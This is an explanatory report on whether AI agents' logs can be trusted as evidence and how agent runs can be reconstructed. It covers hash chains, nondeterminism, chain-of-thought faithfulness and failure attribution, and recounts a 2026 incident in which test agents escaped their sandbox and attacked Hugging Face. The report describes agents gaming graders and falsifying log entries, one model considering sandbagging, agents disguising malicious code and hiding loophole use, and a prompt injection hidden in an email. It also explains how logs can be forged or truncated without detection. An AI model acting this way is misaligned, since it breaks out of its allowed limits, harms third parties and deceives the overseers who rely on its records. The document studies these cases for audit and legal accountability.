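The chain cannot detect an entry that was false when the scaffold wrote it. Suppose a bug makes the scaffold record clause 19 when the search returned clause 14. The codes will be 120, 859, 133 and 971 from the start, and they will all match the log. Even an outsider who received 971 that night could confirm only that nobody has altered the entry since.

An event that the scaffold never logs leaves no gap either. If the scaffold doesn't log the contract search, the remaining three entries get the codes 120, 960 and 760, and every sum is still correct.

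Someone can also cut off the end of the log. If they remove the order for 40 tonnes, the log stops at 098, which is the right code for entry 3. A person who holds the code 726 will know that something is missing, but a person whose last code is 098, received at 11:50, will not.

Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026), in *Agent Flight Recorder*, tested similar attacks on a log of 10,000 simulated events. They edited or deleted an entry at ten positions. A hash chain alone detected nine of the changes but missed the one to the final entry, because nothing came after it. The system detected all ten once it also grouped entries into batches and committed to a code for each batch. Neither method detected a fork, in which an operator keeps two versions of the log with a common beginning and shows whichever suits the audience, because both versions are internally consistent. The researchers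 detected every fork once they recorded the batch codes on a public blockchain, a shared ledger that no single company can rewrite.

The researchers measured these rates on their own system, using attacks they chose. The system does not aim to guarantee that a log is complete, because an action that bypasses the recorder never enters the log.

### Putting the codes out of reach

A company can make a log harder to alter by sending each entry to write-once storage, where it cannot be changed or deleted until a set date. US securities regulators have long accepted this for brokers' records. The protection depends on who controls the settings. Amazon's storage service, for example, offers one mode in which specially authorised staff can still delete a locked file and a stricter one in which nobody can. Write-once storage also preserves any entry that was false when it was recorded.

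A trusted timestamp lets an outside party confirm that a log existed by a certain time. Under an internet standard called RFC 3161, a company sends a hash of the file, but not the file itself, to a timestamping authority, which signs the hash together with the time. The signature proves that the file existed by then, so nobody can write a log in March and pass it off as January's. *NovaFabric* (2026) applies such a timestamp to the complete record of an agent's session. But a dishonest operator could have two versions of a log timestamped on the same night and later reveal only one.

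Depositing the latest code with an auditor, a public log or a blockchain addresses that problem, as long as the operator cannot secretly deposit a conflicting code elsewhere. Bindschaedler and colleagues estimate that depositing a code after every 100 events would cost $2.30 per 100,000 events on a cheap network built on top of Ethereum, and $6,885 on Ethereum itself. They see little need for a blockchain when the parties can agree on an outside party in advance. For a company's internal audits, they consider a hash chain and write-once storage sufficient.

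The parties in the tubing case already have a contract, so the manufacturer could be the outsider. The scaffold would only have to email the manufacturer the latest code at the end of each run. Sending it after every 100 entries would be too infrequent, since the tubing run takes only four entries in the toy log and they might sit unprotected until the next day.

Someone independent of the operator has to store the codes used to check the log. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) points out that an append-only log within the operator's own systems may reveal tampering, but people still have to trust the operator. If the vendor's engineers run the agent and the server that stores the codes, they can change both the log and the codes.

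Privacy law may require a company to delete personal data from a log that it has promised never to alter. *aiAuthZ* encrypts the content and computes the chain from hashes of it, so the operator can erase the content later without breaking the chain. The remaining record shows that the agent made a request and whether the system allowed it. For example, it would prove that a contract search took place but not which clause the search returned, so the operator should not erase anything that could decide a dispute.

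### Matching the log against other people's records

Investigators can find out what a log omits only by checking it against a second record. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) proves this with two hypothetical versions of the same month. In one, the agent sends two emails, both with a person's approval. In the other, it also sends a third email without approval and leaves it out of the log. The two logs are identical, so nobody who reads only the log can tell which version happened. Signatures and hash chains don't help, because they verify equally well in both.

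Zhao's main example is an invented firm that says a person approves every external email its agent sends. The agent's signed log lists three emails with attachments, and its codes all verify. The firm's mail gateway, which every external email must pass through, shows four. The agent may have sent the fourth outside its logged path, the log may have dropped an entry, or a person may have sent the email from the same account. Zhao therefore concludes that the sender can't be determined until another record shows who it was.

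For another of the firm's emails, the agent's log records a click on "confirm" in the chat window, but the server that issues permissions has no matching approval. If the server's log is complete, this email disproves the firm's claim. Proving the claim would be much harder, because the firm would need evidence that every email went through the gateway and an approval for each one.

Zhao also cites a September 2026 experiment in which Dai and colleagues introduced 28 omissions and false entries into the log that an agent's software kept about itself. A hash chain over that log flagged none of them, while a separate log kept outside the software flagged all 28.

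In the tubing case, most entries have a possible counterpart that the vendor does not control.

| Entry in the vendor's log | Record held by someone else |
|---|---|
| Email read | The supplier's sent copy and the manufacturer's received copy, but not the converted text the model saw |
| Contract search | The manufacturer's file-access log, if it keeps one; the developer's copy of the passages sent to the model |
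| Price changed | The manufacturer's database log |
| Order placed | The supplier's ordering portal |

The disputed entry is the one that other records corroborate least. A file-access log may show which contract the agent opened but not which clause reached the model. If the developer kept a copy, it would show the clause, but that copy is also one of the first records to disappear.

Matching also requires the two records to contain the same details. If the vendor's log records only "order placed", it can't be checked against the portal's figure of 40 tonnes. Zhao finds this weakness in a September 2026 draft from the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes technical standards for the internet. The draft requires tamper-evident audit records, but its minimum fields include the action an agent requested but not details such as the recipient of an email. It is a working draft and creates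 no legal duty. An ISO standard on AI system logging, ISO/IEC 24970, had reached its final draft by September 2026, and a European one was awaiting approval.

### What it costs to run

These protections add too little processing time to justify leaving them out. Bindschaedler and colleagues measured a median of 20.3 microseconds to write a plain log entry and 47.6 microseconds with their full system. Storage rose from 272 to 512 bytes per entry. About one entry in a hundred took around 30 milliseconds because the software had to close a batch and sign the batch's code, but it could do that in the background.

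In *AuditWeave* (2026), hash-chained recording took 93 times as long as plain recording, which only added an item to a list in memory and so took almost no time. The chained version still handled about 44,600 events a second on one processor core, whereas a single call to a model often takes longer than a tenth of a second. A purchasing agent that makes a few dozen tool calls a night would not slow down noticeably under either system.

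### What the vendor's engineer can swear to

The engineer who signs the certificate can describe how the scaffold writes entries, who had permission to change them, and how the log was exported. The engineer can also recompute the codes and confirm that they match. If only the vendor held the latest code, the engineer cannot rule out that a colleague with administrator rights rewrote the chain before the export. The engineer can swear that the log includes every search only by explaining why the agent could not search without the scaffold recording it, ideally with tests as evidence.

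A federal court would probably admit the log anyway. Rule 901(a) doesn't require the vendor to rule out every possibility of tampering, and doubts about an employee's account of the employer's own system generally affect how much weight the jury gives the log. The manufacturer can question the engineer, ask for backups and administrators' access records, and point out that the vendor had the motive and the means to edit entry 2.

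A log's weight as evidence also depends on which side relies on it. If the log showed that the search returned the notice clause and the agent ignored that clause, the manufacturer could use the log against the vendor, and a jury would have little reason to think the vendor had invented evidence against itself. The version with clause 19 helps the vendor, which wrote it, so it needs outside support much more.

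A possible Rule 901(c), aimed at deepfakes, would raise the standard for some disputed logs. A party claiming that an item was fabricated with generative AI would first have to present enough evidence to support that finding. The other side would then have to persuade the judge that the item was more likely than not authentic, and according to the draft note, testimony from a witness with knowledge will not ordinarily be enough. The draft covers text, so it would apply to a log fabricated with a chatbot but not to one that an engineer had edited by hand.

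*Proof Is Becoming a Subscription* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the committee's reporter has suggested listing facts that could support such a challenge, such as missing metadata, inconsistent timestamps and gaps in the chain of custody that leave room for tampering. The committee has not approved the draft and sees no need for it yet, partly because only fifteen of the 931 judges who answered a survey in early 2026 had encountered a deepfake challenge.

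Until such a rule exists, the manufacturer's best protection is to have received the log's final code on the night of the run. If the scaffold had emailed the manufacturer the code 726 when the run ended, and the log produced in court ended in 971, the engineer would have to explain the difference.

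## Experiments on whether an agent's run can be reconstructed and explained

Suppose the vendor's log of the copper tubing order is genuine and shows that the contract search did return clause 14, on notice of price rises. The parties want to know why the agent ordered 40 tonnes anyway. An engineer could run the agent again, read the reasoning it wrote at the time, or search the log for the step where the run went wrong. Researchers have tested all three methods, mostly on benchmark tasks rather than real accidents.

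### Why the same input can produce a different answer

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It computes a probability for every possible next token, and the software usually picks one at random according to those probabilities. This step, called sampling, is one reason a model can answer the same question differently. An engineer can remove this randomness by setting the "temperature" to zero, which makes the software always pick the most probable token. An engineer can also repeat the same random choices if the seed, the number that starts the random number generator, was recorded.

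A model's answers can still vary at temperature zero. In September 2025, Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* traced the remaining variation to rounding. Computers store a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers can change the total. Suppose a computer keeps three digits. If it adds 4 to 1,000, it rounds 1,004 to 1,000, then adds another 4 and gets 1,000 again. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 1,008, which it rounds to 1,010. A large model does billions of calculations for each token, and when two tokens have nearly equal scores, a tiny difference can change which one the model picks.

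The order changes mainly because of other customers' requests. A server processes requests in batches, and the programs that do the arithmetic divide up their sums differently for different batch sizes. The purchasing agent's actions at 11:52 could therefore have depended on how many other customers were using the server. Many engineers had thought the order varied because a chip's many processors finish at unpredictable times, but when the lab repeated one matrix multiplication 1,000 times on the same chip, the results were identical.

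The lab gave Qwen3-235B, a large open-weight model, the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. All of them began with the same 102 tokens. At the next token, they split between 992 that gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight that gave it as "New York City". That difference is harmless, but an agent acts on what it writes, so a small change early in a run can lead it to run a different search and then place a different order.

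### Repeating a run exactly

The lab fixed this by rewriting the arithmetic programs so that they add in the same order whatever the batch size. All 1,000 answers were then identical, but the new programs were slower. On a smaller model, a job that normally took 26 seconds took 42 with the improved version. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports similar success with SGLang, a widely used program for running models. One test produced as many as 18 different answers in 50 trials with ordinary settings, and only one in deterministic mode.

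Few commercial services are likely to run this way all the time. According to *LLM-42* (2026), a single request that needs exact arithmetic can force the whole batch onto the slower programs and cut its output by 56%. Newer designs reduce this slowdown. *CoRun* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026), for example, keeps most of the fast programs and pads each batch to a fixed size while the model is generating text. It handled 15% to 324% more work than servers using the earlier remedy.

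The guarantee in *CoRun* holds only if the weights, sampling settings, hardware, software and division of the model among chips all stay the same. *Vosti* (2026) adds that consistent arithmetic is not enough if the server's scheduler or cache supplies different input. A year later, an engineer would need records of all these conditions, as well as the prompt, to repeat a run exactly.

The exact mode must also have been on during the original run. If the purchasing agent ran on an ordinary server, turning that mode on afterwards would give the engineer a repeatable answer, but not necessarily the one the agent gave that night. To be certain of recovering the original answer, the engineer might have to recreate the batch, including other customers' requests.

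Agents add another difficulty because their input includes replies from tools. An engineer can feed the model the logged replies instead of calling the tools again, but this works only while the new run matches the old one. If the model searches for "price adjustment" where it originally searched for "notice period", the log contains no reply to the new search.

A partial replay avoids much of the trouble. The scaffold gives the model the recorded text up to a chosen step, and only what follows is new. *Who&When Pro*, a benchmark of 12,326 failed runs, used exact replay to repeat the first part of a successful run, then introduced an error and let the agent continue. The researchers controlled the whole set-up, but an investigator who depends on a vendor and a developer would not.

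### Running it many times

An exact copy of the tubing run would mostly repeat what the log already shows. To find out how often the agent would make the same order, an engineer has to run it many times with the randomness left in. This needs no special arithmetic, and the engineer can do it without the weights if the developer still offers that version of the model and the vendor supplies the settings and the recorded inputs.

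Repeated runs can also test what caused an agent's action. Suppose the supplier's email contained hidden text telling the agent to accept the new price. The engineer restarts the agent 200 times from the moment it received the email, and it places the order 120 times. The engineer then deletes the hidden text and runs the agent another 200 times, and it places the order 30 times. Ignoring chance variation, at most 30 of the first 120 orders would have happened without the hidden text, so the text caused at least 90 of them, or 75%. A court would ask a similar question about causation, though this estimate assumes that the reruns reproduce the conditions of the original run.

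Rare behaviour is harder to study. In the Feynman test, eight answers in 1,000 were "New York City". Somebody who asked the question 50 times would have about a two-in-three chance of never seeing that answer. A vendor that reruns its agent 50 times without reproducing the logged behaviour has therefore not shown that the log is wrong or that the agent would not repeat the behaviour.

Counting failures does not explain them either, because a count does not show whether the agent or the test was at fault. Kirgis and colleagues studied how 13 models did on a customer service test with 50 airline tasks. On average, the models completed 20.8% of the tasks on all five attempts. The researchers then reviewed the logs, with AI models doing a first pass and people checking the results, and found faults in 25 of the tasks. In nine, the expected answer contradicted the policy given to the agent. Eight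 had ambiguous instructions for the simulated customer, and eight had database or grading errors. Without those 25 tasks, the average rose to 40.0%.

The logs also showed that simulated customers could talk GPT-4 Turbo into improper refunds, credits or upgrades about four times as often as Gemini 2.5 Flash, although the two models had similar scores.

### What the reasoning leaves out

The agent's chain of thought may omit why it ignored the clause, even though it looks like the best evidence of the reason. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Anthropic, 2025) tested how far such text can be trusted by giving two models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured one answer. If a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had probably influenced it, so a faithful account of its reasoning would mention the hint.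 Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in 25% of such cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39%.

The researchers also trained models in six settings where a loophole gave high scores for wrong answers. The models learned to use the loophole more than 99% of the time. In five of the six settings, they mentioned it in their reasoning less than 2% of the time.

These tests may understate how useful reasoning is for investigating agents, because a model can follow a simple hint without working anything out. Later in 2025, the research group METR tried hints that took real work to use, and found that the models' reasoning nearly always revealed them. An agent may well need several written steps to work out how to get around a spending limit, but it may not need them to accept a price from an email.

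Training also affects how far investigators can rely on a model's chain of thought. Ezell and colleagues describe an OpenAI agent whose chain of thought set out a plan to cheat on a test by skipping some checks. But they cite evidence that penalising a model for writing such thoughts can teach it to hide the behaviour. An investigator would therefore want to know whether the developer had trained the model on the content of its reasoning.

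The opposite problem is reasoning that had no effect on what the model did. In one case that Kirgis and colleagues list, OpenAI's o3 model considered deliberately underperforming on a test of its abilities, then answered honestly. A lawyer could present a passage like that as strong evidence, but it doesn't prove that the model acted on the plan.

For the tubing order, a sentence in the model's reasoning such as "the email tells me to ignore the notice period" would be strong evidence that the model had noticed the hidden text. If the reasoning never mentioned the text, its absence would be weak evidence that the text had no influence. That evidence would be even weaker for a customer who can get only a summary written by another model, since the summary might have left the sentence out.

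### Finding the step that went wrong

Somebody also has to find the decisive mistake in a log that may run to hundreds of steps, a task researchers call failure attribution. They give a person or an AI model the log of a failed run and ask which step caused the failure and, if several agents worked together, which one was responsible. Who&When, a benchmark published in 2025, has 184 such runs with human-supplied answers.

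*DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, October 2026) tested the simplest approach, which is to show a model the whole log and ask which step caused the failure. Three recent models named the exact step in only 15% to 18% of the Who&When runs. The paper's own method first maps which steps used information from earlier ones, then traces how a mistake spread. It found the right step in 52.7% of runs with the best of the three models, and the responsible agent in 72.3%.

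The decisive error is much harder to find in long runs. *LongRCA Bench* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) collected 1,140 failed runs averaging 156 steps. Half of the runs continued for at least 48 steps after the decisive error. In one, an agent planning a trip mistook a nightly room price for the price of two nights, and later checks corrected a different mistake in the budget but did not correct this one. The best method found the exact step in 24.1% of runs. It named the responsible role in 51.1%, not far above the 40.3% achieved by always naming the most common role for that type of task.

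The main experiment used only DeepSeek-V4-Flash, and a stronger model might do better. However, *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) found that larger models did not consistently do better on Who&When, and in one comparison a model did worse than one a third its size.

Some published scores are far higher, but they come from runs in which researchers planted the errors. Deng and colleagues reached 80.3% on 300 runs from *Who&When Pro*. Xu and Gao (2026) showed in *Auditing Failure Attribution* why such scores can mislead. They examined 311 of the benchmark's runs, in which an agent plays a text game about household chores. A simple program found the planted error in all 311 by checking the words in each step's reasoning, without comparing steps. GPT-4.1 read the whole log and found 58.8% of the errors.

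Xu and Gao also trained small models on these runs until they reached at least 99.7% accuracy. The recorded reasoning stopped at the step with the planted error, and the models had learned to rely on this flaw in the data. When the researchers added plausible reasoning after that step, accuracy fell by 31 to 99 percentage points. A company could therefore truthfully advertise a diagnostic tool as more than 99% accurate, yet the tool could blame the wrong step when used in court. Before relying on such a tool, a judge would want to know its error rate on failures that nobody had planted.

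### When experts disagree

People also have trouble identifying the step where a run went wrong. In *LongRCA Bench*, 22 graduate students in computer science labelled the runs. When two of them independently read the same log, they chose the same step 40.3% of the time, and in 38.1% of the comparisons their choices were more than 20 steps apart. In *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems*, Kim and colleagues (2026) paid three experienced AI engineers to mark every faulty step in 289 logs. Of the steps marked by at least one engineer, only 16.2% were marked by all three, and 56.1% were marked by just one.

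In and colleagues conclude that many failures have several reasonable explanations, so a benchmark that accepts only one answer for each failure underrates the models. One expert may think the agent should have searched the web first, while another accepts its decision to write a program. The objection to the benchmarks is fair, but it would do little to help a claimant who has to prove one cause.

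Other studies found more agreement. In *TRAJDEBUG* (2026), at least two of three annotators agreed on 98.2% of customer service runs and 91.9% of longer programming runs. Any two of three people are more likely to agree than a particular pair, and the customer service runs averaged only 29 steps.

People also agree more when the question is broader. *Verifying the Verifiers* had people sort failures on a programming benchmark into categories that distinguish an agent's mistake from a defect in the task itself. Their agreement was 0.929 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. The best AI system, which could run the code and the tests, reached 0.833. Weaker models tended to attribute the agent's mistakes to the task. A court may therefore get a more reliable answer by asking experts whether the agent or its surroundings failed than by asking for the exact step.

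Part of the disagreement concerns what "decisive" means. Deng and colleagues look for the earliest error that, if corrected, would have made the run succeed. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, look for the point where failure became inevitable. If a later check was supposed to catch a mistake and missed it, they blame the check. In the tubing case, the decisive error under the first definition might be the agent's acceptance of the emailed price. Under the second, it would be the missed check, if the scaffold had one meant to compare new prices with the contract. Two honest experts could therefore read the same complete log and blame different parts of the system, possibly built by different companies.

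### How much each record adds

Chen and colleagues also ran the closest thing to a direct test of how useful records are. They collected 220 failed runs from three agent systems and saved the text each component received, its outputs, the tool logs, and the system's configuration and design. They then removed some of these records and asked an AI system to find the cause of each failure. In the last row of the table, the AI system had all the records and could also rerun the agent.

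| Records available | Right component | Right step |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs, without inputs or configuration | 54% | 17% |
| Outputs and configuration, without inputs | 56% | 19% |
| Outputs and inputs, without configuration | 57% | 23% |
| All records | 66% | 30% |
| All records, with reruns | 67% | 33% |

Inputs or configuration alone added two to six percentage points to the success rate for finding the step, but both together added 13. A log of only what an agent did is therefore a poor substitute for one that also shows what it received and how its owners had set it up. Reruns added only three points, or about seven more successes in 220 runs. They may be more useful in a dispute like the tubing case, where the parties already suspect a particular cause and want to test it.

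The AI system in this test had the correct answer to the task. With all the records but without that answer, its accuracy in finding the step fell from 30.3% to 26.1%. After an accident, investigators often know that the result was wrong but still argue about what the agent should have done.

The value of the chain of thought is harder to measure. When Xu and Gao removed the reasoning text from the household game runs, the success rate of three models fell from between 56% and 59% to between 11% and 15%. But the researchers who built the benchmark had planted each error by adding an instruction to the agent's prompt, and the resulting reasoning was easy to recognise. On another benchmark, a program that read one step at a time found 65.7% of planted errors but only 20.0% of natural ones. The drop that Xu and Gao measured is therefore a poor guide to how much reasoning text would help after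 a real accident.

### Looking inside the model

With the weights, an engineer can also feed the complete recorded text back into the model and recompute the probability of each token the agent wrote. Rounding may change these probabilities slightly, but it cannot change the course of the run, because the model generates no new text. If the order for 40 tonnes had a probability of 98% at that point, it was not a freak result, but at 1% it may have been an unlucky sample.

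The same calculation recovers the model's activations, the internal numbers it produces while processing text. Nobody has to store them during the run if the developer still has the weights and the exact text, including the raw reasoning.

Activations can sometimes show what a model's written reasoning leaves out. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, a 2025 Anthropic study, traced the internal steps of Claude 3.5 Haiku. In one example, a user gave the model a hard calculation and suggested an answer. The model wrote out what looked like ordinary working, but the trace showed that it had worked backwards from the user's suggestion. An investigator would like to trace any influence of the hidden text in the supplier's email in the same way.

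That falls well short of explaining an accident. The researchers said their method gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and those prompts were short. None of the failure-attribution benchmarks above supplies the failing agent's own activations. One tool in Xu and Gao's comparison uses activations from a separate model that reads the log afterwards. The tool found 77.8% of planted errors and 30.9% of natural ones.

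The table applies these results to the tubing order.

| Record | What it can help to establish | What it cannot establish alone |
|---|---|---|
| Transcript | Whether clause 14 reached the model, and what the agent did next | Why the agent ignored the clause, or how often it would do so again |
| Chain of thought | Which reasons the model wrote down | Whether it left out the reason that mattered |
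| Settings | What the manufacturer and the vendor allowed the agent to do, and what a rerun has to copy | What happened on that night |
| Weights | How probable the order was, and whether it becomes less likely without the hidden text | What text the agent received |
| Activations | In some cases, whether the hidden text influenced the decision | A reliable account of a whole run |

The weights and activations are of little use without the transcript, because nobody would know what text to give the model. An investigator who can save only one record before it expires should therefore save the transcript, including both inputs and outputs.

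## What the incident investigations of 2026 could and could not establish

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test of how well models exploit flaws in software, in an environment that should have had no internet access. Some of the tasks were impossible. Agents that should have worked alone began leaving each other messages on an internal server, reached the internet through it, and attacked Hugging Face from 11 to 13 July, looking for ways to cheat on the test.

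OpenAI and METR each published a report on the incident on 26 August. Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, wrote METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They had OpenAI's cooperation and transcripts with the raw chain of thought. Few claimants will get as much, but even these investigators could not settle some basic questions.

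### What Hugging Face's own logs showed

Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (16 July 2026), its logs held more than 17,000 events from the attack. Its staff ran AI agents over the whole log and within hours had rebuilt the timeline, mapped the credentials involved and separated real damage from decoys. They also found that the attacker got in through a malicious dataset.

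Hugging Face could not tell from its logs who was responsible. The company could see that an autonomous system had carried out the attack, but it did not know whether the agents ran on a commercial model with its safeguards bypassed or on an unrestricted open-weight one. A victim's logs record the commands that reach its servers, but not the instructions or reasoning behind them.

OpenAI did not know either, and on 17 July it contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the break-in had affected OpenAI's data. Two days later, an alert led OpenAI to investigate unusual activity on its research servers. On 20 July, its staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored in an outside account, and they contacted Hugging Face again. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials during its own clean-up, and its investigation had also found the name of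 an OpenAI server and the same outside account.

The two companies identified the attacker by comparing their records. Until then, Hugging Face had a good account of what had happened but did not know whom to hold responsible. A smaller victim might never have found out, especially if the developer had not looked into the alert.

Safety filters on commercial models also hindered both investigations. Hugging Face first tried to analyse its logs with these models, but the filters blocked requests that contained real attack commands. It switched to running GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on its own machines. METR had similar trouble with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol until OpenAI gave it a version without the cybersecurity filters. An expert working for a claimant may have neither the hardware to run an open-weight model nor a developer's help in removing the filters.

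### Six days at OpenAI

METR's team spent six days on OpenAI's premises over three visits between 29 July and 16 August. They spoke with nine OpenAI researchers in some depth. They could not search OpenAI's systems directly, but they could ask for data. METR took no payment, though it accepted free use of OpenAI's models and estimates that it used about $400,000 worth of credits.

OpenAI set the period under investigation as 26 June to 13 July. The two sides agreed on seven questions: which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did, why they did it, whether they concealed it, how they worked together, and whether the test contributed. The agreement excluded three subjects that a claimant suing for carelessness would need to know about: the adequacy of OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the damage, and the quality of OpenAI's own investigation.

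Jackson and Ford (2026), in *The report into OpenAI’s escaping models reveals a deeper problem*, object that the model's developer chose the investigators and decided what they saw. OpenAI invited the investigators back twice and shared much more data than it had at first, and METR praised its openness. But OpenAI provided the better data voluntarily, and another developer could refuse.

OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the report, except the general scope and terms of the work. METR states that OpenAI removed nothing important to METR's conclusions except where the report notes it. The private version contained over 100 excerpts of raw reasoning. OpenAI allowed thirty in the public version, so METR paraphrased some of the others. METR stands by its findings but acknowledges that it worried about discouraging other developers from inviting outsiders in, and that this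 affected judgement calls in the drafting. An investigator with a legal right to the records would have less reason to worry about this.

### From 30% of the activity to more than 90%

On the first visit, the team began with about 80 transcripts and 150,000 entries from the agents' message board. When they asked for more, OpenAI supplied about 200 further transcripts and, late on the last day, all 1.2 million entries. OpenAI had chosen the transcripts by searching for signs of the intrusion, so it could easily have missed agents that helped less directly.

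METR checked the set of transcripts by taking 100 random messages from the message board and looking for the transcript of the agent that wrote each one. It could find the transcript for only three of the 15 messages about the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI repeated the check with a larger sample and estimated that the transcripts covered roughly 30% of the agents' activity.

For the third visit, OpenAI used a simpler rule to select transcripts, supplying 1,196 from ExploitGym runs from 7 to 13 July that mentioned the message board. This brought the total to about 1,300. METR sampled another 100 messages, traced 93 of them to the exact actions that produced them, and identified the probable source of six more. It concluded that the transcripts now covered slightly over 90% of the activity on the board.

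A court could order the same check in a much smaller case. Suppose the salmon wholesaler obtained a random sample of 100 bookings from the freight broker's system, and the broker could find the agent's transcript for only 30 of them. The judge would know that about 70% of the transcripts were missing without reading any. The check needs a second set of records, and it cannot detect an agent that left no trace in either set.

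The fuller dataset changed the findings. Jackson and Ford quote Redwood's Ryan Greenblatt as writing that the team's understanding "shifted greatly" on the last visit. On that visit, the investigators first worked out how the largest joint projects had developed and learned that agents had falsified some of the records. If OpenAI had stopped after the two days it first planned, METR would have had a draft with no confident conclusions.

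### Missing times and missing stretches

Each transcript had an approximate start and end time, but the individual actions had no timestamps. OpenAI told METR that it could not recover them with the time and computing power available. METR therefore looked for moments when an agent happened to see the real time, for example after running a command that printed the date, and estimated the rest. If a transcript showed 10:00 at step 100 and 10:30 at step 160, the method would put step 120 at 10:10. The estimate would be wrong if one slow command had taken up most of that half hour.

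METR tested the method by hiding about 139,000 known times and estimating them. The median error was 12 seconds, and 99.8% of the estimates were within five minutes, but the worst was off by about nine hours. METR warns that these results overstate the method's accuracy, because known times tend to occur close together. The estimates are good enough to show how the attack grew over several days, but they are weaker evidence of which of two agents found a flaw first if both found it within a minute of each other.

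Most transcripts also lacked some of the agent's activity. The agents' working environments sometimes reset and erased recent history. METR estimates that the transcripts are missing 3% to 4% of what the agents did after finding the board as a result. One agent wrote in its reasoning that it could see messages it had sent but did not remember sending.

METR also does not know why a large share of the agents stopped at the same moment early on 12 July, and this gap may matter more. These agents came from two batches that had started at different times, so a fixed time limit does not easily explain the stop, though a technical fault might. A claimant would want to know whether a person had stopped them, because that person might have known about the attack a week before OpenAI connected the attack to its own tests.

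### Records that agents had falsified

METR found at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the total, in which agents had falsified some entries to fool the program that graded the test. All the attempts it found were small and obvious. METR could not rule out subtler ones, and the AI tool it used to search for falsified entries had missed some that the researchers already knew about.

OpenAI reached a different conclusion. In its report, it describes attempts to tamper with logs but says that none of those it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors see. Both conclusions could be true if the monitors read a different log from the one OpenAI gave METR. Neither report settles this, and METR did not see OpenAI's report before publishing its own. A court would need the engineers who run the logging system to explain which log METR received and which the monitors read.

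A hash chain would not have exposed these entries, because they were already false when the system recorded them. Rule 37(e) would not help much either, because the agents falsified the entries before anyone expected a lawsuit. An agent's attempt to fool a grading program is also hardly evidence that its developer meant to keep information from an opponent in court. Hugging Face could only argue that the transcripts deserve less weight.

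The message board has a similar weakness. OpenAI copied it on 20 July, a day after agents gained administrator rights over the computers that hosted it. METR saw agents try and fail to delete messages. It thinks it unlikely that they altered the copy in any important way, but could not be certain.

### An AI that read the evidence

Many of the transcripts were millions of tokens long. If the average was three million tokens, or roughly 2.25 million words, a person reading 250 words a minute would need 150 hours to read one transcript and about a hundred working years to read all 1,300.

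METR therefore had GPT-5.6 Sol read them. The model produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, and Greenblatt half-jokingly called the result a "slop-vestigation". The researchers checked the analysis where they could and caught several errors. In one case, the model had overlooked a large amount of data behind a draft chart, and in another it had invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The researchers expect that other errors remain.

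GPT-5.6 Sol was also a questionable choice of reader, because about 5% of the agents in the attack ran on it. METR found that its analysis often took the viewpoint of the agent it was describing. For example, when an agent hid a malicious code change behind a harmless description, the analysis did not make clear that this was deceptive. METR found no specific case of the model lying, but was not confident that METR would have noticed one.

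Some findings depend on this analysis more than others. The number of message board entries is a simple count, but the estimate that about 700 of some 1,200 agents joined the attack comes from the model's classification of transcripts. In court, the opposing party could ask how often the model misclassifies transcripts, and METR's spot checks do not give an error rate.

### Why the agents did it

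METR could use the chain of thought to investigate the agents' motives, which Hugging Face could not do from its own logs. The Iowa Attorney General (2026) and 14 other state attorneys general wrote in early August that the agents had meant to steal an answer key. OpenAI's report also describes an attempt to find or steal solutions. METR concluded that most of the agents mainly wanted to learn how the grading program worked, since many already believed their own task was impossible.

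METR's figures are consistent with both explanations. Its AI reader examined 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour and found that 97 showed interest in the grading program and 89 in solutions or other agents' runs. When it had to pick one main motive for each agent, it chose the grading program for about 60% and solutions or other runs for about 30%. METR did not have time to check these labels carefully. The evidence about what the agents understood is firmer, because many wrote in their transcripts that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task and still went ahead.

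The investigators could not test whether the agents would have done something worse. About 95% of the agents ran on an unreleased research model that OpenAI deactivated and encrypted after the incident. METR could not query it, and OpenAI told METR that its own researchers could not either. Restricting access was a reasonable precaution, but it prevented reruns that could show whether a particular instruction or message caused an action. OpenAI still has the weights, so a regulator or court might one day arrange such a test under tight controls.

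### The clean-up in early July

The agents' message board had an earlier version on the same package server, where agents had exchanged notes since May. By late June, some had taken control of the server. Their activity caused an outage on 4 July, and OpenAI's staff found the intruders the next day.

*Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), which draws on a talk OpenAI gave at a security conference, lists deleting the messages among the steps OpenAI took. According to OpenAI's later report, the company took the server offline and "preserved its storage" before bringing up a rebuilt one. Both accounts could be true, because the messages may have disappeared from the working server but survived on the stored disks. Nobody has shown that the clean-up destroyed evidence. But METR's copy of the board begins on 8 July, after the rebuild, so METR's findings do not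 cover the old messages.

Those messages could still be important. OpenAI trained the research model while agents were using the first board, so the messages might help show where the model learned the habit.

If OpenAI had wiped the disks on 5 July, Hugging Face would probably have had no remedy under Rule 37(e). The break-in was still six days away, and OpenAI's staff were dealing with a fault on their own server. Hugging Face could argue that the duty to preserve began earlier, because agents had used its customers' exposed credentials in May, but it would need evidence that somebody at OpenAI knew about this at the time and expected a dispute.

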